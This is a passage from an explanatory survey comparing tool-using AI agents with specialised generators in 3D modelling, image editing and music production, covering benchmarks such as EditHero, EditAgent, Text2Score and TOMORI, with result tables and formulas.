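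The agent loop did little to improve shapes. Gao and colleagues ran nine of the models in their usual coding harnesses, with 10 to 15 minutes to write, run and revise each script. Almost every script then worked, but the shapes were no closer to the reference objects than those from a single prompt. Fish and lobsters still came out as disconnected pieces. This is probably because Blender reports failed commands but not shape errors, such as a lobster's claw floating beside its body. In CAD, by contrast, tools clearly improved Opus 5.5's shapes on BenchCAD.

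Later harnesses with better feedback improved the shapes. In *3DCodeVerse* (2026), human evaluators preferred objects made with a harness built for 3D work to those made with the models' ordinary harnesses in 69 to 89% of comparisons. *3DHarnessBench* (2026) also finds significant gains from richer tools, although the gains vary between models and settings.

### Agents against generators

Lin, Yang and colleagues provide the most direct test of quality. Their agent, Procedura, plans an object as a set of named parts and the joints between them, such as a peg in a socket. It writes the code for one part at a time, and software calculates each part's position from its joint. The agent normally has to redo a part if its code doesn't compile, or if the part cuts into its neighbour or doesn't touch it. A separate call to the same model then compares renders with a reference picture and lists faults.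 Procedura writes its programs for OpenSCAD, a script-based modelling tool, and uses Blender only for rendering.

This mainly compares agents, with some single-shot entries. Every system received the same descriptions and pictures of 36 machine-like objects, such as excavators and rovers. An AI judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored the results without knowing which system had made them. The last column shows how sharply the surface of a 3D model turns at its edges, given as the angle that only 5% of the edges exceed. The surface of a box turns by 90° at each edge.

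| System | Type | Judge's score | Edge angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedura, Gemini 3.7 Flash | General agent | 0.828 | 98° |
| TRELLIS.2 | Specialised | 0.810 | 73° |
| Procedura, GPT-5.6 Sol | General agent | 0.797 | 105° |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General-purpose, single-shot | 0.792 | 90° |
| Hunyuan3D | Specialised | 0.697 | 35° |
| Direct3D-S2 | Specialised | 0.639 | 53° |

The model that built the winning objects was also the judge. When GPT-5.6 Sol built the objects instead, TRELLIS.2 came out slightly ahead, so the top scores are best read as a tie. The test also suited scripts, because machines have flat faces and repeated parts, and because the judge saw every object in plain grey, without the textures that generators produce.

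The agents have a clearer advantage in mesh structure. Procedura's edges are sharp because its programs define exact planes and cylinders, and each part keeps its name and dimensions.

*Agentic 3D Creation via Joint Agent-Program Design* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems on more ordinary objects, including furniture and toys. These were the original TRELLIS, an agent using BlenderMCP, and the paper's own agent, ADSL, which can give instructions such as "place A on top of B" instead of calculating coordinates. The three scored similarly on an automatic measure of how well the objects matched one set of written descriptions, with ADSL at 69.4, TRELLIS at 68.1 and BlenderMCP at 66.2.

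The generator, TRELLIS, did better when the systems had to copy pictures of 30 toys. It scored 108 on FID, which measures how much two collections of pictures differ (lower is better), while ADSL scored 185 and BlenderMCP 215. FID is unreliable with so few objects, but the gap is large, and TRELLIS also produced visibly smoother surfaces and richer colours.

ADSL took about 15 minutes per object, while TRELLIS.2 took a minute at most. Later changes were quicker. A motorcycle took about 14 minutes, but a cyberpunk version of it took under three because the agent reused the original program.

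### Editing the same object repeatedly

In *EditHero*, Yu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) built sequences of edits in which each step adds, removes, replaces or recolours one part. In one sequence, four consecutive edits replace a covered wagon's cover, and another turns its barrel into a crate. Every edit starts from the system's own previous result, so earlier mistakes carry over.

This comparison covered 416 edits by six agents and four generators adapted for editing. It used two scores, and a perfect result on each is 1. The first measures how much of the required new shape appeared and how much of the unwanted shape disappeared. The second measures how well the edit preserved the rest of the object.

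| System | Type | Requested change | Rest preserved | Typical time per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General agent | 0.62 | 0.98 | 149 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | General agent | 0.53 | 0.98 | 95 s |
| VoxHammer | Specialised | 0.36 | 0.73 | 49 s |
| Nano3D | Specialised | 0.34 | 0.90 | 22 s |

All six agents preserved the object better than any of the generators, and five of them also followed instructions better. The generators rebuild the whole object at every step, so small unwanted changes accumulate. In longer sequences from the full benchmark, the parts that should have stayed the same overlapped with the original by only 0.33 to 0.67 after seven edits.

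The agents were best at removing parts, since code can delete them directly. They were much worse at adding parts, with scores between 0.10 and 0.49. They were not allowed to use generators or libraries of parts, so they had to build each one from simple shapes and often got the size or form wrong.

The test objects were already divided into parts. An agent editing a typical generated mesh would first have to work out which triangles belong to the wagon's cover, so its advantage would probably be smaller.

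### Why wheels suit scripts and animals suit generators

Scripts are efficient for shapes that can be described briefly. A script can make a wheel's 36 spokes from one spoke and a loop, or a row of columns from one column and a spacing. The repetition is exact, and changing one number changes every copy. Generators have no such rule to follow. In tests by Wang, Wei and colleagues, generators struggled with bicycle spokes, and TRELLIS did not follow a request for four curved shelves.

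An animal's face has no comparable formula. Its surface curves differently at almost every point, and people notice small errors in it. A script can approximate the face with spheres and smooth the joins, but the result tends to look like a toy. A generator doesn't need a formula, because it has learned typical surfaces from many examples.

Code can describe natural forms if someone puts in enough work. The reference objects in 3DCodeBench come from Infinigen, a collection of human-written programs for plants, animals and furniture. Half of the benchmark's scripts are longer than 387 lines, and some for creatures and trees exceed 1,000, though some for cabinets do too. An agent can drape a tablecloth with Blender's physics simulation, but the folds of a tailored coat are harder to set up. None of these experiments scored faces or cloth separately, so the case for using generators for them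 rests mostly on how the two methods work.

### Agents that call generators

The developer of a Blender connector can combine scripting with generation by adding a mesh generator to the connector's tools, so that each method is used for the objects it suits. For a street scene, the agent could script the houses and lamp posts, request a dog from the generator, then import, scale and place it. The agent could later move or replace the dog, but the dog's mesh would be as hard to adjust as any other generated mesh.

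Yu, Yu and colleagues designed their generator, MeshAxiom-Base, for use by an agent. The agent supplies a picture and a target number of faces, so it gets a light mesh that code can inspect and edit. With targets of 2,000 to 8,000 faces, MeshAxiom-Base produced meshes closer to the reference objects than TRELLIS.2 meshes that other software had simplified to 8,000 faces. The researchers used the system to build 123 objects and 12 animated scenes.

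The agent can also control the overall shape of the generator's output. Wang, Wei and colleagues had ADSL build a rough model, then used that model to guide the generator TRELLIS, which added surface detail while keeping the proportions. To change the design, the user edits the program and runs the generator again. The researchers show pictures of the results but no scores, so it's unclear how much combining the two methods improves on using either alone.

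## Image editing

People editing a photograph usually want most of it to stay the same. Specialised image-editing models generate a new version of the whole picture and can alter parts the user never mentioned. An agent using editing software can limit a change to one area or setting, but it often needs a generative model to invent missing content, such as the wall behind a lamp that has been removed. Most agents in recent experiments therefore combine editing software with generative models.

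### Two ways to remove a lamp

Suppose someone asks an AI system to "remove the lamp and warm the light" in a photograph of a living room. An image-editing model takes the photograph and the instruction and generates a new picture, usually by diffusion. The photograph guides the process, so the sofa and curtains normally look much as they did before, but the model has generated them again instead of copying them.

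An agent working in Photoshop could do the job in four steps:

1. It selects the lamp, along with its shadow and its reflection in the window.
2. On a new layer above the photograph, it fills the selection with wall.
3. It adds an *adjustment layer*, which stores a rule for changing colours, such as a little more red and a little less blue. The photograph underneath keeps its original colours.
4. It looks at the result and weakens the adjustment if the white curtains have turned orange.

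The selection acts as a *mask*, which gives each pixel a number m between 0 and 1. The software then calculates

result = m × edited + (1 − m) × original

Outside the selection, m is 0 and the original pixel is unchanged. Values between 0 and 1 soften the edge. The user can later hide the fill to bring back the lamp, or make the light less warm with a slider. The image model's picture has no such layers or settings.

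Even with the mask, the fill may still look unconvincing, because the photograph doesn't show what was behind the lamp. Copying nearby texture may be enough to fill in a plain wall, but filling in a bookcase requires a generative model. If the lamp was on, the agent also has to find its glow on the wall outside the selection and remove it. An image-editing model redraws the wall anyway, so it can remove the glow along with the lamp.

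### Measuring unwanted changes

*Agent Banana* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why image models change things that nobody asked them to change. Many models regenerate every pixel, however small the edit. Many also shrink the photograph first, often to about one megapixel. The photographs in the paper's test have 11.8 megapixels, so the small copy keeps less than a tenth of the pixels, and enlarging it afterwards can't recover the lost texture. In one example, Google's Nano Banana Pro distorted the details of a sofa cushion that wasn't part of the request.

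Measuring such damage is difficult because part of the picture is supposed to change. The researchers' benchmark, HDD-Bench, contains 96 sessions of three requests each. After each edit, a program separates the pixels that changed a lot from those that changed little, and treats the second group as background. It then calculates the background's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / e)

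Here, e is the typical error per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, so a higher PSNR means less damage. The benchmark also uses AI to list the objects in each picture and their colours, sizes, materials and shapes. It then checks whether the requested features changed and the others stayed the same.

| System | Type | Requests followed | Other objects preserved | Background PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
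| Agent Banana | Hybrid | 0.849 | 0.871 | 28.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Specialised | 0.911 | 0.861 | 26.6 |
| GPT Image 1 | Specialised | 0.882 | 0.727 | 19.2 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext Pro | Specialised | 0.845 | 0.702 | 26.0 |
| ICEdit | Specialised | 0.595 | 0.687 | 29.2 |

Google's and OpenAI's image models are closely related to the companies' general-purpose models, but they count as specialised here because they return a finished picture directly.

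In Agent Banana, the general-purpose model GPT-5-mini plans the edits and chooses the tools. The system crops the area around the target at full resolution, has an image model edit the crop, and blends the result back into the photograph, so the rest of the picture doesn't go through the image model.

In this hybrid comparison, Agent Banana preserved the background somewhat better than Nano Banana Pro but followed fewer requests. Its typical background error was about 10 brightness levels, compared with about 12 for Nano Banana Pro and 28 for GPT Image 1. Preservation scores need to be read alongside the other scores, because a program that returned the photograph unchanged would preserve the background perfectly. ICEdit has the highest preservation score (PSNR) in the table but often failed to make the requested change.

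PSNR can also miss damage. If a model badly distorts the curtains, the program may classify them as part of the edit and leave them out of the background. Ye and colleagues found that, over several edits, some models' PSNR rose with each request even though their pictures were moving further from the original photograph. The likely reason is that each measurement compares a picture only with the previous one, and once a model has redrawn the room with its own typical textures, redrawing it again changes less.

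### Agents that adjust photo settings

Some agents edit photographs by adjusting the controls in conventional photo software instead of regenerating pixels. *JarvisArt* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a small Qwen model on about 55,000 examples to use Lightroom, Adobe's software for developing photographs. The model takes in the photograph and the request, then writes a list of settings for Lightroom to apply, such as exposure +0.03. It can choose from more than 200 operations and limit them to an area, such as a person's skin or eyes. It doesn't see the effect of one setting before choosing the next, so it can't correct itself as the agent in the lamp example does.

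On 200 photographs, JarvisArt's results were much closer to the reference edits than GPT-4o's, with an average pixel difference of 12.4 compared with 22.8. But an AI judge rated GPT-4o higher for following the request and for overall quality, at 9.18 out of 10 compared with 8.52. The pixel measure favours JarvisArt, because the researchers made the reference edits in Lightroom and took them from the same collection as the training examples. GPT-4o's results date from May 2025, so they are weak evidence about current image models.

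JarvisArt could warm the light in the living room, but its controls only adjust what is already in the photograph, so it couldn't convincingly remove the lamp. *PhotoAgent* (Yao, You et al., 2026) adds generators for this kind of edit. The system suggests several edits, tries out sequences of them on small copies of the photograph, and scores the results. It then applies the most promising edits at full size, using either ordinary image-processing code or a generator such as FLUX.1 Kontext. It keeps the current picture if no result scores higher.

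Yao and colleagues report that their method outperformed the others they tried on 1,017 photographs with the request "make this image better". Such a vague request tests how well the system chooses edits more than how well it carries out specific ones. One edit they describe adds a sun to a dim sky, which may suit a holiday photo but would be wrong for a news photograph.

### How EditAgent works

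*EditAgent* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a hybrid system from Adobe Research and the University of California, San Diego. The general-purpose model Qwen3.8-27B, which CADMAGEDDON also uses, plans the work and judges the results. Its tools include a *base editor* (an image-editing model that can attempt almost any request), generators for particular jobs, and ordinary image-processing code.

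For the living room, EditAgent would work roughly as follows:

1. Qwen splits the request into two steps, removing the lamp and warming the light.
2. It draws a box around the lamp. SAM 2.1, a specialised model, turns the box into a precise outline, which Qwen checks.
3. A fixed set of rules chooses the methods for each step. To remove the lamp, it chooses the base editor and OSOR, a generator trained to remove objects together with effects such as shadows. To warm the light, it chooses the base editor and a formula that changes the colour temperature.
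4. The chosen methods work in parallel from the same picture and produce up to three candidates.
5. Ordinary code measures each candidate and rejects any that breaks a fixed rule, for example by changing pixels outside its mask.
6. Qwen compares the remaining candidates in random order, without being told which method made them. It accepts one or explains what is wrong, and each step gets up to three attempts.

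The accepted picture becomes the starting point for the next step. If the user makes further requests, Qwen also checks that the earlier edits are still in place. In one example, an earlier edit had frosted the window glass. When the user asked for more daylight, the new edit made the glass clear, and EditAgent frosted it again.

The measurements go into a *verification record*, which Qwen sees alongside the pictures. One of them counts the pixels that changed visibly. It describes each colour by its lightness L, its position a between green and red, and its position b between blue and yellow. The difference between two colours is

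ΔE = √((ΔL)² + (Δa)² + (Δb)²)

and a pixel counts as visibly changed if ΔE is above 8. For the lamp, the record includes this count, a map of the changes and a close-up of the area before and after. For the warmer light, it gives the average shift in a and b, along with the brightness, the contrast and the share of overexposed pixels. A rise in b means that the picture has become yellower.

### Why EditAgent uses several tools and measurements

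Xu and colleagues based this design on a test with 600 requests, 20 for each of 30 kinds of edit. Five professional Photoshop editors marked which of two to four candidates per request were good enough to use. The base editor, FLUX.2-klein-9B, produced no usable candidate for 256 requests (43%). The other methods produced one for 175 of those.

Sampling the base editor more often did not make up for the missing tools. Qwen's choice was usable for 45% of the requests when all the candidates came from the base editor, and for 68% when it chose from a smaller set that also included candidates from the other methods.

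The verification records helped most with subtle edits. On 515 requests with at least one usable candidate, where a random choice would be usable 59% of the time, Qwen chose a usable candidate for 71.6% when it scored them one at a time, 73.6% when it compared them side by side, and 81.3% when it also had the records. For sharpening and restoring photographs, its accuracy fell from 65% with one-at-a-time scoring to 37% with side-by-side comparison, then rose to 80% when the records were added. The correct result for these edits looks much like the original, so a judge working by eye can easily choose a more dramatic but worse edit. In CADTests, measurements also helped CAD agents, but extra renders did not.

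EditAgent also starts each new attempt from the same picture instead of repairing its last result. A separate test compared the two approaches on 144 requests, with up to four generated pictures per request for each approach. The professional editors preferred fresh attempts for 102 requests and repeated repairs for 28, with 14 ties. Small errors build up over repeated repairs, as they did for the 3D generators in EditHero.

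### How much EditAgent improves its base editors

Xu and colleagues tested EditAgent with two base editors on three benchmarks. EdiVal contains 572 sessions of three successive requests. Its overall score combines both the share of sessions in which every request so far has succeeded and a measure of how well the edits preserve the rest of the picture. ComplexBench-Edit has 763 compound requests, and Complex-Edit has 8,496 requests of varying complexity. EdiVal and ComplexBench-Edit are scored out of 100, and Complex-Edit out of 10.

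| Benchmark | Qwen-Image-Edit alone | With EditAgent | FLUX.2-klein alone | With EditAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdiVal, after three requests | 47.6 | 55.5 | 53.2 | 59.5 |
| ComplexBench-Edit | 54.4 | 60.8 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| Complex-Edit | 7.37 | 7.45 | 7.68 | 7.71 |

EditAgent improved every score, although the gains on Complex-Edit were tiny. The largest gain, almost eight points for Qwen-Image-Edit on EdiVal, was partly due to the small pictures in that test, which were 512 pixels wide. At 1,024 pixels, Qwen-Image-Edit preserved pictures much better on its own, and EditAgent raised its overall score by only 2.8 points, from 59.8 to 62.6.

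EditAgent's internal judge, Qwen3.8-27B, also scored the results on ComplexBench-Edit and Complex-Edit, which could favour EditAgent. EdiVal uses other models for scoring. EditAgent still improved both base editors on all three benchmarks when Gemma-4-31B replaced Qwen as the internal judge.

To find out which parts of the system helped, the researchers added them one at a time, using Qwen-Image-Edit and the smaller EdiVal pictures.

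| System | EdiVal score after three requests |
|---|---|
| Base editor alone | 47.6 |
| With planning, checks and retries | 49.4 |
| With the other editing methods as well | 52.4 |
| With side-by-side comparison as well | 53.2 |
| With verification records as well | 55.5 |

The extra editing methods and the records contributed the most. EditAgent scored only 49.0 when eight copies of the base editor replaced the extra methods and the records were left out. The base editor still made 69% to 81% of the edits that EditAgent accepted, depending on the benchmark.

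EditAgent's main drawback is that it takes roughly ten times as long as a base editor alone. On EdiVal, EditAgent with FLUX.2-klein used 6.3 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip, compared with half an hour for FLUX.2-klein alone, or about 13 seconds per edit instead of one.

### Comparison with leading image models

The next table compares EditAgent with leading image models after three requests on EdiVal. All scores are out of 100.

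| System | All three requests met | Rest preserved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit with EditAgent | 44.9 | 87.2 | 62.6 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit alone | 41.1 | 87.1 | 59.8 |
| Seedream 4.0 (ByteDance) | 41.6 | 85.9 | 59.8 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 40.1 | 88.5 | 59.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 38.6 | 88.6 | 58.5 |
| FLUX.2-max (Black Forest Labs) | 39.4 | 85.8 | 58.1 |
| GPT-Image-1 (OpenAI) | 38.4 | 75.5 | 53.8 |

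EditAgent has the highest overall score because it follows more requests. It doesn't preserve the rest of the picture any better than the best image models do. Those models have improved quickly, with GPT-Image-1.5 scoring 13 points higher on preservation than GPT-Image-1.

Every system met all three requests in fewer than half of the sessions, although the leading ones met the first request in about three quarters. This is roughly what the calculation used for OSWorld 2.0 would give, since a 76% success rate on each request means a rate of 0.76³, or 44%, for all three.

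The table doesn't include the newest image models. Xu and colleagues compare EditAgent with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 only in example pictures, and they give no scores for the more recent ChatGPT Images 2.5. A newer model might match EditAgent on its own, but EditAgent could also use a newer model as its base editor.

### Using the agent's edits to train image models

An image model can learn from EditAgent's results and then work without the agent. Xu and colleagues ran EditAgent on 40,726 photographs with three to five requests each, using FLUX.2-klein as the base editor. They kept the sessions in which Qwen accepted every edit and removed some weaker ones, which left about 25,700 training examples. Each contained the original photograph, one combined instruction and the final picture.

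For comparison, FLUX.2-klein edited the same photographs on its own, without planning or checking. The researchers then trained two image models on each set of pictures.

| Model | Training pictures | EdiVal | ComplexBench-Edit | Complex-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit | None | 49.7 | 54.4 | 7.37 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | From FLUX.2-klein alone | 48.5 | 55.8 | 7.33 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | From EditAgent | 51.6 | 57.6 | 7.44 |
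| FLUX.2-klein-base | None | 54.5 | 57.8 | 7.52 |
| FLUX.2-klein-base | From FLUX.2-klein alone | 52.8 | 57.5 | 7.35 |
| FLUX.2-klein-base | From EditAgent | 56.5 | 60.0 | 7.62 |

Training on EditAgent's pictures improved both models on every benchmark, while training on the unchecked pictures mostly made them worse. Both sets used the same photographs and instructions, so the difference came from the quality of the edited pictures. On ComplexBench-Edit, training on EditAgent's pictures gave Qwen-Image-Edit about half the improvement it gets from running inside EditAgent, without making each edit slower. An agent's advantage in quality may therefore be partly temporary, because developers can use its best work to train competing specialised generators.

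### Outside agents in Adobe's software

EditAgent's tools are models and scripts, not Photoshop. It saves each accepted picture, so a user can return to an earlier step, but it doesn't produce the separate layers of a Photoshop file.

Adobe is gradually giving outside agents access to its software. It launched Photoshop inside ChatGPT in December 2025 (Adobe, 2025) and a connector for Claude in April 2026. According to Axios' *Adobe brings agentic AI to Firefly, with Claude next* (2026), outside chatbots were to get a lighter version of Adobe's own assistant. Adobe offers Claude users about 40 standard tools without an account, and more if they sign in.

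On 10 November 2026, Adobe (2026) previewed local MCP connectors that will give AI agents much deeper access to Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere and After Effects. A user's preferred agent will be able to edit project files on the user's computer. It could also combine Adobe's software with other connected services, for example by reading a client's brief in Google Docs, editing the project and sharing the result in Slack.

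Adobe says that layers, vector shapes and video sequences will remain editable, and that users can refine the work by hand at any time. In the living-room example, the new wall and the warmer light could be separate layers that the user can adjust or delete. But the agent could instead paste a newly generated picture over the original as a single layer.

The connectors are not yet available. *Adobe Previews Local AI Agents for Four Creative Cloud Apps* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Adobe plans a private beta for early 2027. *« Vous restez notre client »* (Guyot, 2026), a report based on an interview with Adobe's chief technology officer, says several questions remain open.

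Adobe is also adding conventional controls to generative edits. A new Photoshop feature, Generative Restyle, turns edits made with a written prompt into adjustable sliders. Such controls could give users of image models some of the flexibility of an adjustment layer.

### Which edits suit each route

The 600 requests that the Photoshop editors judged give the most detailed comparison by type of edit. The table shows how many of the 20 requests of each type got a usable result from the base editor, and how many got one from any method. The last column leaves out four requests in total, across all 30 types, that had incomplete verification records.

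| Edit | Base editor | Any method |
|---|---|---|
| Apply an artistic style | 20 | 20 |
| Turn into a line drawing | 20 | 20 |
| Add an object | 18 | 18 |
| Replace the background | 18 | 18 |
| Remove an object | 15 | 17 |
| Move an object | 6 | 11 |
| Adjust the contrast | 7 | 19 |
| Change the colour tone | 2 | 18 |
| Sharpen | 2 | 20 |
| Flip horizontally | 1 | 20 |
| Rotate | 0 | 20 |

Image-editing models do better than conventional software when an edit needs new content or a new style. A request to add a dog or replace the background leaves many details open, and the model has to fill them in convincingly. Conventional software does better when a rule defines the result. It can flip a photograph perfectly by reversing the order of the pixels in each row. It also suits changes to colour and contrast, because a formula can make them without redrawing any objects.

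FLUX.2-klein is a small, fast model, and larger image models would probably do better on some of these edits, such as changing the colour tone. They would still have no advantage over ordinary software for an exact flip.

When an object is removed or moved, software can protect the rest of the picture, but a generator has to fill the gap. For the living room, it is probably best to have a generator replace the lamp within a mask and to warm the light with an adjustment layer. An agent is most useful when a request mixes several kinds of edit like this, or when the user expects to revise the result. For a single change to a casual snapshot, an image model alone is faster and often good enough.

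## Music and sound

A music generator can turn one sentence into a finished song, including the singing. A general agent in an audio workstation can write the notes, choose the instruments and mix the tracks, producing a project in which the musician can still adjust every part. The experiments below test separate parts of this work, such as writing notes, adjusting a mix and reading printed scores. None compares complete songs made in the two ways. General-purpose models follow exact mixing instructions well and have become good at reading scores, but the best results in writing notes came from a system that combined a general-purpose model with a specially trained one.

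### From a sentence to a waveform

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the height of the sound wave at one moment. At 48,000 numbers per second in each of two stereo channels, a four-minute song needs about 23 million. According to *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), until 2022 researchers worked mainly on models that write notes. Newer models produce the waveform itself, and commercial services such as Suno and Udio build on that advance.

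Music generators use the same two techniques as other specialised generators. *MUSEBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-made music, lists MusicGen as a model that predicts tokens and Stable Audio Open as a diffusion model. *YuE2* (2026) presents a downloadable generator that combines token prediction with a close relative of diffusion. Given a description of the style and a set of lyrics, it works in four steps:

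1. It writes a score with the melody, chords, key, tempo and sections, using ABC, a notation made of ordinary text characters.
2. It predicts 25 tokens for each second of music, which carry musical detail that is awkward to write in a score.
3. Starting from random noise, it produces 25 groups of 64 numbers per second, which describe the sound.
4. A decoder expands each group into 1,920 samples per channel, which gives 48,000 samples per second.

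The third step uses *flow matching*. During training, the developers mix the clean numbers z₀ from a real recording with noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

The mixture is clean music at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. The network learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from music to noise. To make a new song, it starts with noise and moves in the opposite direction, working on the whole song at once.

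The developers trained YuE2 on about 346,000 hours of music. Ordinary recordings don't come with matching scores, so a second model, SheetSage2, transcribed them.

### Building a song in an audio workstation

Take a slow folk song for a singer and an acoustic guitar. An agent would begin by writing the notes as MIDI, a standard format that stores each note's pitch, starting time, length and force. MIDI numbers the pitches in semitones, and note n has the frequency

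f = 440 × 2^((n − 69)/12) hertz

In a MIDI file, note 60 is middle C, which vibrates about 262 times per second. The file contains no sound, so the agent has to assign each track to a software instrument that plays the notes. It can then add effects, such as an equaliser, which strengthens or weakens chosen frequencies, or a reverb, which imitates the echo of a room. Finally, it sets each track's volume and left-right position. If one guitar note is wrong, the musician can move that note and leave the rest alone.

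*DAWZY* (2025) describes an agent that operates REAPER, an audio workstation that accepts scripts. GPT-5 reads the current tracks and effects through an MCP connector, then edits the project by writing short Lua scripts. The developers also tried open models such as Qwen3-Coder, but these often used invalid track or control numbers. Even GPT-5 needed a special tool for effect settings, because it couldn't reliably convert between units in its own code.

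The Ableton connector mentioned earlier gives an agent much less control, because it only supplies documentation.

### Why voices and guitars are difficult

MIDI suits the piano because a pianist mostly controls which keys go down, when and how hard. A singer also slides between pitches, changes vowels and takes breaths. A guitarist bends and damps the strings, and makes them squeak when moving between notes. A software guitar can play recordings of real notes, but the agent has to specify many of these details for the result to sound like a performance. Lyrics are harder still, because a library of recorded notes can't cover every sequence of words. Convincing singing software usually relies on a model trained on voices, so an agent that uses it is a hybrid system.

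The agent could also try to calculate the sound from scratch. *Probing Audio-Generation Capabilities of Text-Based Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which two language models wrote Python code to recreate 1,500 single notes from detailed descriptions. GPT-4 produced 919 audio files and Llama 3.1 produced 1,163. Many attempts failed because the code relied on outdated or non-existent libraries. The models also struggled to reproduce qualities such as changes in loudness within a note. Current models would make fewer coding errors, but they would still need a formula for the sound of a real guitar. DAWZY avoids this problem by calling MusicGen when the user wants new audio.

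### Who writes better notes

Current models know a good deal of music theory. *Testing LLMs on undergraduate music theory* includes tedious questions designed to overload models, and these overloaded the 2025 models but not current ones. Composing is a different skill, and the evidence on how well they do it is mixed.

*CoComposer* (2025) tested a team of five music-writing agents that used models such as GPT-4o. The agents' music was easier to edit than the output of Google's generator MusicLM, but MusicLM "still produces better music". All of these models are now old.

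*Text2Score* (Bhandari, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared three newer systems. In ComposerX, several GPT-5.1 agents write the notes. MIDI-LLM is a specialised generator that turns text directly into MIDI. Text2Score, the researchers' own system, combines the two approaches. GPT-5.1 plans the instruments, keys, chords and pitch ranges, and a model trained on about 621,000 pieces writes the notes.

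The researchers asked 24 musicians to rate the results from 1 to 5. Each musician judged all three systems on two prompts, watching the score while a synthesiser played it. The last column shows the share of 238 prompts for which each system produced a valid file.

| System | Type | Follows the request | Readability | Musicality | Usable with few edits | Valid files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
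| Text2Score | Hybrid | 3.48 | 3.98 | 3.52 | 3.44 | 97% |
| ComposerX | General agents | 2.94 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2.65 | 50% |
| MIDI-LLM | Specialised | 1.67 | 1.79 | 1.69 | 1.52 | 100% |

The general agents clearly beat the specialised generator, and the hybrid beat both. The musicians rated music only for prompts where ComposerX had produced a valid file, so the ratings don't reflect the many times it failed to produce one. Common faults included bars of mismatched length and missing instrument parts. Software can detect both, so an agent that received the error messages could probably repair many of these scores, as agents do with Blender scripts.

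ComposerX cost $91.56 in model fees for the 238 prompts, compared with $2.18 for Text2Score, although the Text2Score figure excludes the cost of running the trained model.

To see what the general-purpose and trained models each contributed to Text2Score, Bhandari and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1, the general-purpose planner, with smaller models. The share of pieces in the requested key fell from 89% with the largest of these to 69% with the smallest, but the playability of the notes on the chosen instruments stayed between 97% and 99%. The general-purpose model therefore mattered most for interpreting the request, while the trained model handled the practical limits of each instrument.

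All three systems used the same synthesised playback, so this experiment doesn't show which route produces better recorded sound.

### Listening tests of finished songs

The listening tests of finished songs compare generators with one another. In the tests in *YuE2*, experts heard pairs of songs without knowing which system had made each. YuE2's developers generated eight songs per prompt and entered the best. The table leaves out ties.

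| Opponent | Preferred YuE2 | Preferred Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Suno v4.5 | 57.3% | 30.5% |
| Suno v5 | 40.4% | 39.9% |
| Suno v6 | 31.6% | 59.3% |

*Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar test with professional raters, who preferred Qwen-Music to Suno v5.5 by 50.3% to 49.7%. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) points out that when the margin of error for a difference like this includes zero, the data don't show that either system is better or that the two are equally good.

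Automatic scores can rank music systems in the wrong order. On SongBench, YuE2's selected songs scored 6.96 and Suno v6's scored 6.56, yet the experts preferred Suno v6 by nearly two to one. YuE2's developers had used SongBench's musicality rating to choose among the eight songs, which probably inflated YuE2's score. An agent that relied on such a score to improve its own songs could overrate them in the same way.

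Writing a score first improved the finished recordings. When the model and prompts were the same, experts preferred the songs with a written score by 49.3% to 34.6%, and they also preferred their melodies and chord progressions. As in Text2Score, the system did better when it worked out the structure before the details.

Neither listening test included an agent working in an audio workstation. *ARRANGE* (Tan, 2026) describes an agent that layers vocals, but Tan made the listening judgements personally, which is much weaker evidence than a blind test with independent listeners. For the folk song, a generator has the advantage of being able to sing, but no result here measures the size of that advantage.

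### Generators with editable parts

Music generators are also adding audio workstation controls. In 2025, Suno launched Suno Studio, an editor that can export a song as MIDI or as *stems*, which are separate recordings of parts such as the voice or drums.

With a guitar stem, the user can make the guitar quieter or add an effect, but can't easily move one wrong note inside a strummed chord. MIDI allows that edit, but the user loses the original guitar sound because a software instrument has to replay the part.

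YuE2 lets the user edit the score, for example by changing a chord, and then generates a whole new recording from it. In the developers' experiments, such edits changed the intended melody or harmony and largely preserved the rest of the music. Details of the singing and playing can also change, because each recording is generated from scratch.

A general-purpose model can make these edits because the score is ordinary text. If a user asked for a more hopeful chorus, an agent could rewrite the melody and chords before YuE2 performed them. The developers demonstrate this combination of agent and specialised model in a case study rather than a controlled comparison. The approach resembles the use of ADSL with TRELLIS in 3D modelling.

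### Setting effects from a description

Mixing suits agents better than singing does, because the recordings already exist and the agent only has to choose settings. Several systems turn a word such as "warm" into settings for an audio effect. *Text2FX* (2024) adjusts 18 equaliser settings and 23 reverb settings using CLAP, a trained model that measures how well a sound matches a description. LLM2Fx uses a language model to predict the settings. *FxSearcher* (2025) searches through settings for six effects and uses Gemini to judge its results against those of Text2FX and LLM2Fx. *InstructFX2FX* (2026) extends the idea to several rounds of requests.

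These systems process one recording at a time, whereas a mix contains many tracks that affect one another. Wang and Li (2026), in *TOMORI*, tested whether general agents could edit a complete REAPER project. They took a song with its original tracks, rebuilt its mix with the help of an optimisation program, and had a professional engineer refine it. They then divided the work into 110 small edits and described each in three ways. For one edit, the instructions were roughly as follows:

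- **Exact instruction:** raise the left main microphone by 1 decibel around 950 hertz.
- **Described problem:** the equaliser cut too much around 950 hertz, so bring a little back.
- **Described sound:** the microphone sounds too hollow in the middle, so restore some body.

A change of d decibels multiplies the height of the wave by 10^(d/20), so 1 decibel makes those frequencies about 12% stronger. The score measures how much of the audible difference from the engineer's version each edit removed:

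error reduction = 1 − (difference after the edit) / (difference before it)

Edits that made the difference larger count as zero. The table shows the averages.

| Model | Exact instruction | Described problem | Described sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.3% | 48.5% | 32.0% |
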